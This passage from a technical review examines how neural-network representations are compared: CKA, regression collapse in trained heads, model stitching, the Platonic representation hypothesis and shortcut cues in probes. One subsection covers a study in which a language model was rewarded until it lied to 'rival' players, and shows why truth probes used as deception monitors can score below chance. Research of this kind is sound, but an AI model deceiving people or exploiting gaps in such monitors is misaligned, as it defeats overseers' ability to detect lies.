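This holds for any two encoders, including A and its untrained copy, even if the hidden layers differ in width. With several targets, the table of dot products in the simplified model's solution again depends only on the targets and the penalties, so heads with equal penalties also have a CKA of 1.

The calculation applies to the training texts. The head doesn't have the rating of a test text, but if its features stay on the line, they are proportional to the head's centred prediction. CKA between the two hidden layers then equals corr(f₁, f₂)², which is 0.84 for the two heads whose predictions correlate at 0.92. This only restates the correlation between the predictions, so it adds no evidence that the heads have similar internal structure.

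### Collapse in deeper layers

Collapse can also occur in layers before the last. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained eight-layer perceptrons on robot data and on the running times of GPU programs, and image networks on driving and age prediction. In each network, several layers near the output met their conditions for collapse, one of which is that CKA between a layer's features and the target is close to 1. They define a collapsed layer as one that "exclusively contains information about the target".

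If two networks each have a layer that closely matches the target, those layers must also be similar to each other. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of dot products, so the bound for correlations also applies to it. Two layers that each have a CKA of 0.95 with the target have a CKA of at least 0.80 with each other.

Collapse again depended on weight decay, though less consistently. On the driving images, networks with little or no weight decay predicted well without collapsing. On the running times, the features moved into a few dimensions even without weight decay, but they didn't line up with the weights. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that dropout and greater depth can also cause features to collapse when weight decay is zero or mild. Turning weight decay off therefore doesn't guarantee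 that a head will avoid collapse.

The two groups disagree about whether collapse is a good sign. Rangamani and Unal saw little difference between training and test loss in their collapsed networks and concluded that these networks generalize. The 2025 study compared networks across a range of weight decay and found higher test error in the collapsed ones on five robot tasks. The features in those collapsed networks often had fewer dimensions than the target, so they could not reproduce all of it. Either way, the target determines the geometry of a collapsed layer.

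Labels have a similar effect in classification. Kornblith and colleagues found that, on a dataset with ten classes, the penultimate layers of image networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) measured how well image encoders' embeddings could be clustered across many datasets. After an encoder trained without labels was fine-tuned with them, its pattern of results correlated much more with those of label-trained networks than with its own earlier pattern.

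### From whole networks to heads on frozen embeddings

A purely linear head has no hidden layer to collapse. Its weights apply only to the coordinates of the encoder it was trained on, so it can be compared with a linear head trained on another encoder only through their predictions.

The theory has a gap for heads with hidden layers, because the simplified model lets training place the features freely, while a real head has to compute them from fixed embeddings. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) points out that freely placed features exist only for the training examples. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) analyses classification with fixed inputs and a penalty on the features. With one hidden layer, the best solution is collapsed if the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples. It cannot be collapsed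 if no plane separates the classes. With two hidden layers, the best solution is collapsed for almost any data if the first layer is wide enough. These results don't establish whether training reaches the best solution.

A collapsed solution exists in the politeness study. An unpenalized linear map can reproduce any 400 ratings from 768-dimensional embeddings, so every hidden unit can compute the rating plus a constant large enough to keep the result positive. The features then lie on a line, whichever encoder produced the embeddings. It is less clear whether weight decay favours this solution, because the solution may require large weights in the first layer.

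The closest experiments each differ from training a regression head on frozen embeddings. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) added multilayer heads to classification networks and found clearer collapse in the last layer as the heads got deeper, but it trained the heads and networks together. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) trained linear classifiers on frozen encoders. It measured collapse in the frozen features and found that tighter clustering by class went with better accuracy. That clustering came from the encoder, which had not been trained on the new labels.

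The claim that regression heads on different frozen encoders collapse to the same geometry is therefore a plausible inference. A researcher can easily test it by training the same multilayer head on A, B and the untrained copy, then computing CKA between the heads' hidden layers. If A's head is as similar to the untrained copy's head as it is to B's, the similarity between A's and B's heads is not evidence that pretraining made the encoders alike.

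### Five encoders that tie on hand pose

Shkolnikov (2026) reports a case in which heads trained on very different encoders scored about the same. Fourteen vision and vision-language models were frozen, and a linear head was trained on each to predict how far each of the five fingers bends in photographs of hands. The training set had 6,400 images and the test set had 1,600. Five encoders scored between 0.547 and 0.559, and all ten pairs among them passed a statistical test of equivalence with a margin of 0.03.

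Their frozen embeddings were much less alike. CKA between pairs of the five ranged from 0.412 to 0.744. SigLIP 2 and CLIP, both trained to match images with text, had the lowest of these values, but their scores differed by only 0.008. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two image encoders from the same family, had a CKA of 0.881, but their scores differed by 0.033. Across all 28 pairs of eight encoders, the rank correlation between CKA and the difference in score was 0.03.

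That last figure is limited evidence, because Shkolnikov estimates that 28 overlapping pairs can reliably reveal only a correlation of about 0.5 or more. The eight encoders' scores also span just 0.08, so there is little variation for CKA to predict. Still, the SigLIP 2 and CLIP pair shows that equal scores don't require similar embeddings.

The tie did not extend to other targets. The table gives R² for two of the five tied encoders and for DINOv2, which fell just outside the tie.

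| Encoder | Finger angles | Head pose | Head pose, attention pooling | Gaze direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.559 | 0.455 | 0.787 | 0.546 |
| DINOv3 | 0.556 | 0.607 | 0.838 | 0.787 |
| DINOv2 | 0.523 | 0.532 | 0.892 | 0.582 |

The head-pose test involved only four people. The gaze images came from 15 people and were split at random, so the same faces probably appear in both the training and test sets. But two encoders that tie on fingers differ by 0.24 on gaze, and a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

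Shkolnikov interprets the tie as "functional convergence without representational convergence", meaning that the encoders have come to support the same measurement by different internal means. Shkolnikov presents this as a weak form of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models converge on a shared representation of the world, but also offers a simpler explanation. The target has five dimensions and the embeddings have 1,024, so many different projections can predict the target about equally well.

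The dimensionality explanation accounts well for the low CKA. A linear head for five angles uses at most five directions of the embedding, while CKA depends on all of them, weighted by how much the embeddings vary along each. Two encoders can therefore differ in everything the head ignores without affecting its score.

A low-dimensional target doesn't explain why the scores are equal, however. If it were enough to make encoders tie, all fourteen should have tied, but their scores ran from 0.425 to 0.559. Two further networks that learned only from the labels of a standard image dataset scored 0.379 and 0.405. The result also depended on information in the embeddings, since shuffled targets and random-number embeddings both gave strongly negative scores. Raw pixels also gave strongly negative scores, but they give the head more than 50,000 inputs for 6,400 examples, so a poor score was likely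 whatever they contained. An untrained copy of each encoder would have been a fairer comparison, but the study's list of controls doesn't include one.

The target and the type of regression head also contribute to the tie. For all five encoders, R² was about 0.70 on the ring finger and below 0.20 on the thumb. Thumb angles varied much less than the others in these photographs, so this shared pattern comes at least partly from the data. For head pose, the ordinary regression head received an average over all parts of the image. When Shkolnikov let the regression head learn how to weight the parts, DINOv2's score rose from 0.532 to 0.892 and overtook DINOv3's, though the test set was used to decide when to stop training these heads.

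The evidence therefore supports functional convergence only in the sense that five encoders make finger angles about equally available to a linear head that averages over the image. It doesn't show that the encoders process hands in the same way or that the heads make the same predictions. Two heads that each have an R² of 0.70 on the ring finger could have predictions that correlate at only 0.40, and the thumb scores don't guarantee any agreement.

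### Measure similarity before the head

A comparison of two encoders should therefore use their frozen embeddings, which the ratings can't have shaped.

A trained head can also discard information that the encoder represents. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows this for self-supervised image training, where developers attach a temporary head to the encoder and remove it afterwards. A linear probe classified images with 52.27 per cent accuracy from the features before the head and 37.55 per cent from the features after it. The encoder and head were trained together in this case, but the information was lost within the head.

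CKA on frozen embeddings still needs a baseline. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that two random networks can have a high CKA simply because each keeps similar inputs close together. Its corrected CKA, which adjusts for similarity among the inputs, was 0.43 for such a pair, well below the value for a pretrained network paired with a fine-tuned one. The result also depends on which texts are used. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), how well a similarity found on one dataset holds on another depends mainly on the encoders' training objective.

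Linear CKA also depends on the number of texts. For two sets of independent Gaussian noise vectors with d dimensions and n examples, the standard formula gives about d/(n + d). With 768 dimensions and the 500 politeness texts, that is 0.61, even though the sets are unrelated. In the hand-pose study, with 8,000 images and 1,024 dimensions, it would be only 0.11. CKA requires no ratings, so the researcher can easily avoid the problem by running 10,000 unlabelled texts through A, B and the untrained copy. This lowers the value for pure noise to 0.07, and she can then check whether A is closer to B than to the untrained copy.

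## What a successful trained connection says about two models

CKA compares two encoders without labels, but it doesn't show whether one network could perform its task using the other's internal vectors. Researchers test that by stitching, which means joining the first layers of one frozen network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer and measuring how well the combined network performs.

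### How stitching works

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed the method from earlier work by Lenc and Vedaldi. The method has five steps.

1. Take two trained networks, the sender and the receiver, and freeze both.
2. Cut both at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Connect them with a stitching layer, which multiplies the sender's vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In image networks, where activations form a grid, this is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position.
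4. Train only the stitching layer, usually on labelled examples of the task.
5. Compare the stitched network's test error with the receiver's own.

The difference between the two errors is the stitching penalty. If it is zero or negative, researchers call the networks compatible at that layer. Many go further and conclude that the networks hold similar information.

Bansal and colleagues found penalties of at most about 3 percentage points between image networks that started from different random weights, and at most about 5 between networks trained with and without labels. CKA for the second kind of pair varied from 0.35 to 0.9. They took the low penalties as evidence for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They also argued for stitching over CKA because appending 1,000 random numbers to each of an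 encoder's embeddings lowers its CKA with other encoders, but a stitching layer can give those numbers zero weight.

A stitching layer that is too flexible could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

Still, a stitched network has the same structure as an encoder with a trained head. The sender is the encoder, and the stitching layer and the rest of the receiver form a head with most of its weights fixed in advance. At the last possible cut, even the fixed part stops mattering. Only the receiver's final linear layer remains there, so for a sender vector h the class scores are

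V(Mh + c) + b = VMh + (Vc + b)

where M and c belong to the stitching layer and V and b to the receiver. If the rows of V are linearly independent, as they usually are when there are more features than classes, training can make VM any matrix of its size. The result is an ordinary linear probe on the sender, and its best possible score is the same whichever receiver the researcher chose.

### Stitching networks that use different information

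Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether compatible networks necessarily contain similar information by building networks whose information they controlled. They gave each digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its own background colour, so that every 0 was on red and every 1 on green. A network could classify these images by colour or by shape. They then trained one network on digits with random background colours, which forced it to use shape, and another to name the background colour behind random digits.

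On the images where colour and digit matched, the shape network alone was 97.8 per cent accurate. With the colour network as sender, the shape network as receiver and a cut before the first residual block, accuracy rose to 99.9 per cent. The pair was compatible at all five cuts. The usual reading would be that the two networks had learned the same thing, even though one classifies by colour and the other by shape.

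A network trained to name colours may still pass on some information about shape, which the receiver could be using. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a sender trained on plain colour patches and a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and they trained and tested the stitching layer on colour patches alone. The receiver scored 99.0 per cent on its own digit images. The stitched network scored 100 per cent on the colour patches at every cut, although the patches contained no shapes. The stitching layer had learned to turn red into activations that the receiver classifies as 0.

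An untrained sender also reached 100 per cent in this test, because untrained layers keep different colours apart and the stitching layer needs nothing more. The check that Bansal and colleagues used can therefore give different results on different tasks, so a low penalty is hard to interpret unless someone has run that check on the same task.

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a single digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a stitching layer, but moved every label up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. When the cut was at a later layer, the stitched network matched the original's accuracy. The network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, yet the stitching layer converted the representation of a 7 into one that the second half classified as an 8.

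The experiments also included larger networks and other kinds of data. The table gives accuracy at the first, third and last of six cuts, next to the receiver's accuracy on the comparison task. Stylized ImageNet alters the ImageNet photographs so that texture is useless for classification and networks must rely more on shape.

| Sender → receiver | First cut | Third cut | Last cut | Receiver alone |
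|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.39 | 61.53 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.61 | 17.60 | 49.17 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet, ten classes → bird song | 15.40 | 25.00 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 96.59 | 100 | 76.13 |

The bird-song result is weaker than it appears. The receiver identifies ten species from spectrograms of their songs, and its accuracy is compared with the stitched network's accuracy on photographs. The stitched network is more accurate only at the last cut, where, as the formula above shows, it is just a linear probe on the ImageNet network, which had already learned to classify such photographs. Smith and colleagues present these larger experiments only as support and rest their claims on the controlled ones.

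### What the noise result shows

Smith and colleagues generated the clustered noise in the last row without a network. For each class, they drew one random vector with the shape of the activations at the cut, then made thousands of examples by adding small random offsets to it. The test examples used the same class vectors. Every example therefore encoded its label by construction, much as a colour patch does.

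The 100 per cent score therefore shows that stitching accuracy doesn't depend on what the clusters stand for. It doesn't show that stitching can get the right answer from inputs with no information. If each noise vector had received its own random label, accuracy on new vectors would have stayed at chance.

At the last cut, a linear map can send random class clusters to activations that the receiver classifies correctly. An ImageNet receiver of this type has 2,048 features there and 1,000 classes. A thousand random centres in 2,048 dimensions are linearly independent, so some matrix sends each centre to any chosen point, such as the receiver's normal activations for a photograph of that class. Vectors with small offsets from a centre land close to the same point. The connection is more restricted at earlier cuts. With 64 channels on a 7×7 grid, there are 3,136 activations, and a general affine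 map between two such sets would have about 9.8 million parameters. A 1×1 convolution has only 4,160, but that was still enough to make noise compatible with the digit classifier too.

When Smith and colleagues widened the noise clusters, accuracy fell. For one digit classifier whose own accuracy was 98 per cent, the noise gave 99.7 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 96.0 per cent at a radius of 1.0. They conclude that most of their stitches worked because the sender's vectors were well clustered by class, regardless of what the clusters were based on. Any two good classifiers of the same images meet this condition at their later layers, where features tend to cluster by class.

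The networks that Bansal and colleagues stitched together learned from natural images without a planted colour cue, and they may well use similar features. But low penalties would also be expected if the networks sorted the images into the same classes in different ways.

Low penalties are also poor evidence that one representation is better than another, although Bansal and colleagues had proposed using them that way. In the colour experiments, this would imply that each of two networks was better than the other. The network trained on plain patches, as the sender, improved the shape network from 97.8 to 99.9 per cent, and the shape network, as the sender, improved the patch network from 68.6 to 98.5 per cent.

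### Matching the labels or matching the activations

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trace part of the problem to the way the stitching layer is trained. Write f(x) for the sender's activations at the cut, g(x) for the receiver's own activations there, and R for the receiver's remaining layers. The usual method, task loss matching, chooses the stitching map T to minimise

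average of loss(R(T f(x)), y)

where y is the label. Direct matching instead minimises

average of ‖T f(x) − g(x)‖

which contains no label. It asks the stitching layer to reproduce the activations that the receiver would have computed from the same input, and ordinary least squares can solve it.

Balogh and Jelasity tested both methods on ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti), all trained to classify the same images. First they stitched together layers within the same network. Any reasonable measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself. Then they compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, where the best match for a layer should be the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each measure identified the correct layer.

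| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as less similar to itself than to some other layer. Training began from the direct-matching solution, which does not make this error, so training on the labels made the measure worse.

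To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to separate the receiver's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors distinguished the task-trained stitching layer's output from normal activations almost perfectly. The stitching layer had learned to produce vectors that the receiver does not normally compute but still classifies correctly. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the stitched activations resembled normal ones.

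Direct matching also suits the politeness study better. A stitching layer between two 768-dimensional text encoders has 590,592 parameters, far more than the 400 training ratings can determine. Direct matching needs no ratings, so the researcher can fit the map on as many unlabelled texts as she likes. She should still repeat the test with the untrained copy as sender.

The two critiques disagree about failed stitches. Balogh and Jelasity think failure under task loss matching is still good evidence that two networks are functionally different, because the method is so permissive. Smith and colleagues object to such arguments because training may have missed a map that exists. Their own failed stitches are ambiguous for this reason, since they trained each of the larger stitches for only 20 epochs with no tuning. A failure after a thorough search would be stronger evidence of a functional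 difference.

### Testing what the sender cannot distinguish

Direct matching doesn't solve the problem with colour and shape. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a sender on images that each contained a coloured pixel giving away the class. The sender learned to rely on the pixel and scored little better than chance on ordinary photographs. They then stitched it to a receiver trained on ordinary photographs, using images that contained both cues. At deep layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the receiver under every training method, including direct matching. This is probably because the receiver's deep activations depend mostly on the class, so reproducing them is close to reproducing the label.

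Their remedy pairs each training image x with a second image, x′, that produces nearly the same sender activations at the cut. They make x′ by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activations nearly match those for x. They train the stitching layer on the x′ images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and then test it on ordinary images.

If the sender detects only the coloured pixel, x′ may have the right pixel and otherwise look like static. The receiver, which relies on the object in the photograph, gives an unrelated response to static. The stitching layer learns to reproduce that response, so its output is wrong on ordinary images. If both networks depend on the same features, the receiver responds to x and x′ alike, and the stitching layer works. The targets have to come from the receiver, because with the original labels x′ would be a stand-in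 for x and the test would be no stricter than before.

With this change, agreement between the pixel sender and the photograph receiver fell to chance. Agreement fell off most slowly for a network stitched to itself, then increasingly fast for one with different starting weights, one first trained without labels, and the pixel network, in that order. The method also made it harder for the stitching layer to exploit a planted pixel that neither network had seen in training. Standard stitching exploited such pixels under every training method, but the new method often reduced the effect to almost nothing.

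It also changed the conclusion of previous stitching experiments, which had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial images (images with small changes designed to fool a classifier) work much like ordinary networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between the two kinds, and the resistant networks were more similar to one another than the networks in any other pairing.

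The method has been tried only on image classifiers, and nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check it against. The method would need to be adapted for text, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) cites stitching results as part of the case for a much broader hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and networks trained on either should come to represent the world that produced both.

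They expect convergence because fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, because large networks are more likely to find the best representation, and because networks tend to learn simple solutions. They also prove it for an idealized case. Suppose each event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one caption. A contrastive network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs, and under mild conditions its best embedding f satisfies

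f(x₁)·f(x₂) = log[P(x₁, x₂) / (P(x₁)P(x₂))] + constant

where P(x₁, x₂) is the probability that the two observations occur together. The one-to-one correspondence makes these probabilities the same for images as for captions. An image network and a text network would therefore have the same table of dot products, apart from a constant. Real captions leave out much of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover them.

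Some of the evidence that different models represent the world alike depends on a trained map. It includes the stitching results of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Bansal and colleagues. It also includes work by Merullo and colleagues, who connected an image encoder to a language model with one linear layer and got good captions, and LLaVA, which makes a similar connection with a small multilayer perceptron. The objection from Smith and colleagues applies to all of these results, and to equal scores from trained heads, such as those in the hand-pose study. It is somewhat weaker against the captioning results than against a ten-class stitch, because a caption for a new picture requires far more detail than a class label. The captioning results show that the image encoder makes this detail available to a linear map. But the map learned from paired images and captions how to translate between the two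 models, so its success does not show that they represented the world alike before it was trained.

In their main experiments, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models without training a map between them. They embedded 1,024 Wikipedia images with the vision models and the images' captions with the language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each set of embeddings. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, up to a score of about 0.16, where chance is about 0.01. No head or stitching layer can have created this agreement, because the experiments used none. It can hardly come from surface features of the inputs either, since pixels and words have none in common.

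Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Huh and colleagues rely mainly on such comparisons. The colour and digit classifiers that Smith and colleagues use are also poor counterexamples to the hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues apply it to models that do well on many tasks and say that special-purpose models may not converge.

### How strong the evidence from frozen vectors is

Comparing frozen vectors avoids the stitching problem, but model size can inflate the scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider models get higher CKA by chance, and that deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best score from. They corrected for both by randomly re-pairing images and captions, recomputing the best score each time, and measuring how far the real score exceeded these chance scores. After this correction, the correlation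 between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other, which they say refines the hypothesis without refuting it.

However, neighbour overlap depends heavily on the number of items. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set from which neighbours are drawn. The overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 with 1,024 items but 0.008 with 15 million. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so it is the same in both models. In a large set, the nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions about the same make for the language model. Pairs of models of the same type kept their overlap as the set grew. Koepke and colleagues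 infer that image and text models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

Later evidence that models agree beyond small neighbourhoods is mixed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model. More capable models also shared more of these links, which suggests that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods, although agreement on exact distances was much weaker. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88 per cent of such shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap.

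Shi and colleagues also question the correction that weakened the CKA trend. The maximum over layers expected by chance rises with the effective dimension of the features, and subtracting it can remove a trend that exists at individual layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the CKA trend kept its original direction after correction. They attribute at least part of the collapse in neighbour overlap to using ten neighbours even as the set grows, which makes the test much finer. They regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

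Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, call the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and offer an explanation. They propose that every model encodes an object's attributes as a sum of directions, one for each attribute, and that models differ in how they weight the attributes and how much noise they add. Objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in any good model, even if the exact distances differ. Models should also agree more on things they have seen often, and language models and text encoders did agree more on common words than on rare ones.

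The frozen-vector evidence supports some convergence between capable image and text models, at least in their broad categories. For encoders A and B, which both read text, neighbour overlap needs the same untrained baseline as CKA, because shared wording alone can make two texts neighbours in both encoders. Randomly re-pairing the texts doesn't correct for this, because it removes the effect of shared wording too.

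## Shortcuts that survive a held-out test

If polite texts tend to be longer than rude ones, a head can use length as a shortcut, and test texts from the same source won't expose it.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

Three conditions make a cue available as a shortcut:

1. The head can decode the cue c from the embedding.
2. c correlates with the target y in both the training data and the test data.
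3. c is not the property that the evaluation is about, so the correlation may be missing in other data.

The head uses the shortcut if its predictions change with c while the property stays the same. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, also distinguishes correlations in the data from those the classifier uses. It counts an attribute a as spuriously correlated with a label y if P(y | a) ≠ P(y), and notes that a classifier may rely on only some of these attributes. An attribute that causes the label would also satisfy this inequality, so the third condition is still needed. *Probing the Probes* (2025) has a version of that condition, in which a spurious feature predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it.

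To see why a random split doesn't help, sort the 500 texts into polite and rude, and into long and short. The counts might be:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 200 | 50 |
| Rude | 50 | 200 |

Length alone gives the right answer for 80 per cent of these texts. A random split draws the training and test texts from the same table, so the test set has about 40, 10, 10 and 40 texts from the four cells, and a head that uses only length scores about 80 per cent on it. A head that uses politeness but makes mistakes on a fifth of the texts in every cell gets about the same score. The two heads score differently on the 20 conflict examples, the texts whose length and politeness disagree. The length head gets all of them wrong, and the politeness head gets about 16 right. Twenty texts give only a rough estimate, but with cross-validation the researcher could score the heads on all 100 conflict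 texts in the data.

Without those 100 texts, the "polite" and "long" labels would be identical. Any head would get the same score for politeness and length on every split, so you couldn't tell from the data which one it had learned. More texts from the same source wouldn't help.

A head can even seem to find a property that the embedding lacks. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained probes to predict a concept from representations that lacked it but contained another feature. The probes' accuracy was about 50 per cent (chance) when the concept and the feature were uncorrelated, and it rose as the correlation grew.

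### When the cue predicts the label perfectly

If a cue and a property both predict the training labels perfectly, the penalty on the weights decides between them. Code the labels as +1 and −1, and suppose the embedding stores the cue c along one direction with size a and the property p along another with size b. A linear head with weights w₁ and w₂ on these directions predicts aw₁c + bw₂p. In training c equals p, so only the sum aw₁ + bw₂ affects the fit, and the smallest weights that produce a given sum are proportional to a and b. The prediction is therefore proportional to

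a²c + b²p

On a conflict example c = −p, so the prediction follows whichever of the cue and the property has the larger coefficient. If a is twice b, the head classifies every conflict example by the cue, even though the embedding encodes the property perfectly.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this with a planted cue. They drew handwritten digits with ten textures, one for each digit, and trained logistic-regression heads to name the digit from ten frozen representations: raw pixels, two networks with random weights, and seven pretrained encoders. They varied how often the texture matched the digit in the heads' training images. In the conflict test images, each digit had another digit's texture.

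| Training images with matching texture | Accuracy, matched test images | Accuracy, conflict images | Conflict images classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 75% | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

The encoders are the same in every row. They made the digits decodable with an accuracy of 0.589 when texture was uninformative, yet heads trained with a perfect cue ignored the digits almost completely. Between the first two rows, the matched score rises by 24 points while accuracy on conflict images falls by 8, so the more impressive score belongs to the heads that are worse at recognising digits. (Park and colleagues describe the matched images as keeping the training correlation. In the 50 per cent row, accuracy could then hardly exceed 0.75, so most of these images must show the digit's own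 texture.)

The same pattern appeared when they laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. Accuracy on conflict images fell from 0.569 with uninformative textures to 0.114 with perfectly informative ones. For one encoder, a vision transformer, two sets of heads had nearly identical matched scores of 0.894 and 0.891. The first set, trained with textures that matched half the time, scored 0.725 on conflict images. The second, trained on degraded images whose textures always matched, scored 0.037.

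Park and colleagues also tested the heads on photographs without the texture. Heads trained with a perfect cue scored 0.356 on these, well above both chance and their score on conflict images. They had learned something about the objects, but a conflict test alone would have understated how much, because a conflicting texture usually outweighed it.

A cue that is easy to decode doesn't always have this effect. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, planted cues in 99 per cent of the training examples for a sentiment task and fine-tuned whole language models on them. Gemma 3 1B scored 60.2 per cent on ordinary text when the cue was capital letters and 84.2 per cent when it was a speaker label, although both cues were highly decodable.

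### Truth probes that fit two targets at once

Perfect correlation can also come from the design of an experiment. Some AI safety researchers hope to detect deception with heads that decode the truth from a language model's internal vectors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make such a head score below chance on a model trained to deceive. A below-chance score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

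The experiment is a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Suppose a head is trained only on ally trials, with the true bit as the label. In those trials the true bit is always the answer the task prescribes, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe are the same head. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

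On rival trials the two labels are opposites. AUROC is the probability that the head gives a random example labelled 1 a higher score than a random example labelled 0, counting ties as half. Reversing the labels swaps the two examples, and therefore

AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

A truth probe that scores far below chance is thus an excellent probe for the prescribed answer.

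Jayabahu rewarded the language model Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, heads trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. Heads trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same vectors, so a linear head could still recover the truth from them. The heads trained on both had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu ran no comparison at equal size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

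Aliasing doesn't force a head to follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and heads trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and compared two heads on the same trials. One had trained on ally trials with the instruction under test, and the other on ally trials with a reference instruction. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so validation on ally trials could not have distinguished them, but on rival trials the first head's AUROC for truth was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986.

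The remedy is to include training examples on which the candidate labels disagree. For a deception monitor, that means labelled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have before they catch it lying. The bit also appears explicitly in the prompt, so even the successful heads may be decoding a retained copy of the prompt.

### Continuous cues and targets

Politeness ratings and text length are both continuous, so the data has no natural conflict cells. If the rating y and the length c are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and have correlation r, the best linear head that uses only length predicts rc and has an R² of r². With r = 0.8, R² is 0.64, about the same as the heads in the politeness study. On new texts whose length is unrelated to their politeness, this head's squared error averages 1 + r², so its R² is −r², or −0.64.

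Most heads would combine the cue with whatever the embedding encodes about the property. Suppose the embedding also holds a noisy reading of politeness, p = y + e, where e has variance s² and is independent of y and c. The best linear head gives p and c the weights

(1 − r²)/(1 + s² − r²) and s²r/(1 + s² − r²)

The weight on length is zero only if the reading has no noise or length is uncorrelated with the rating. With r = 0.8 and s² = 1, the weights are 0.26 on the reading and 0.59 on length, and R² is 0.74. On texts where length no longer tracks politeness, the same head's R² drops to 0.04. A head trained on p alone would have scored 0.50 on both sets of texts. The embedding contained politeness, but the head fit the original data better by also using length.

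In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what they call deep spurious regression, where the target is continuous, the cue is categorical, and the distribution of the target given the cue differs between training and test data. The test should cover every combination of cue and target. In one experiment, networks either classified digits or predicted a digit's rotation angle, and each background colour usually appeared with a particular range of answers. When a colour appeared with an unusual digit, the classifier nearly always failed. The regression network's error grew gradually as the angle moved away from the colour's usual range, so a single cut-off between normal and conflict examples would have hidden much of the pattern.

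Xu and colleagues therefore divide the target into bins and report the error for each combination of bin and cue. When a network predicted age from photographs, with race as the cue, its average error was 7.4 years. The error was 4.3 years for combinations with more than 100 training images and 9.8 years for combinations with none.

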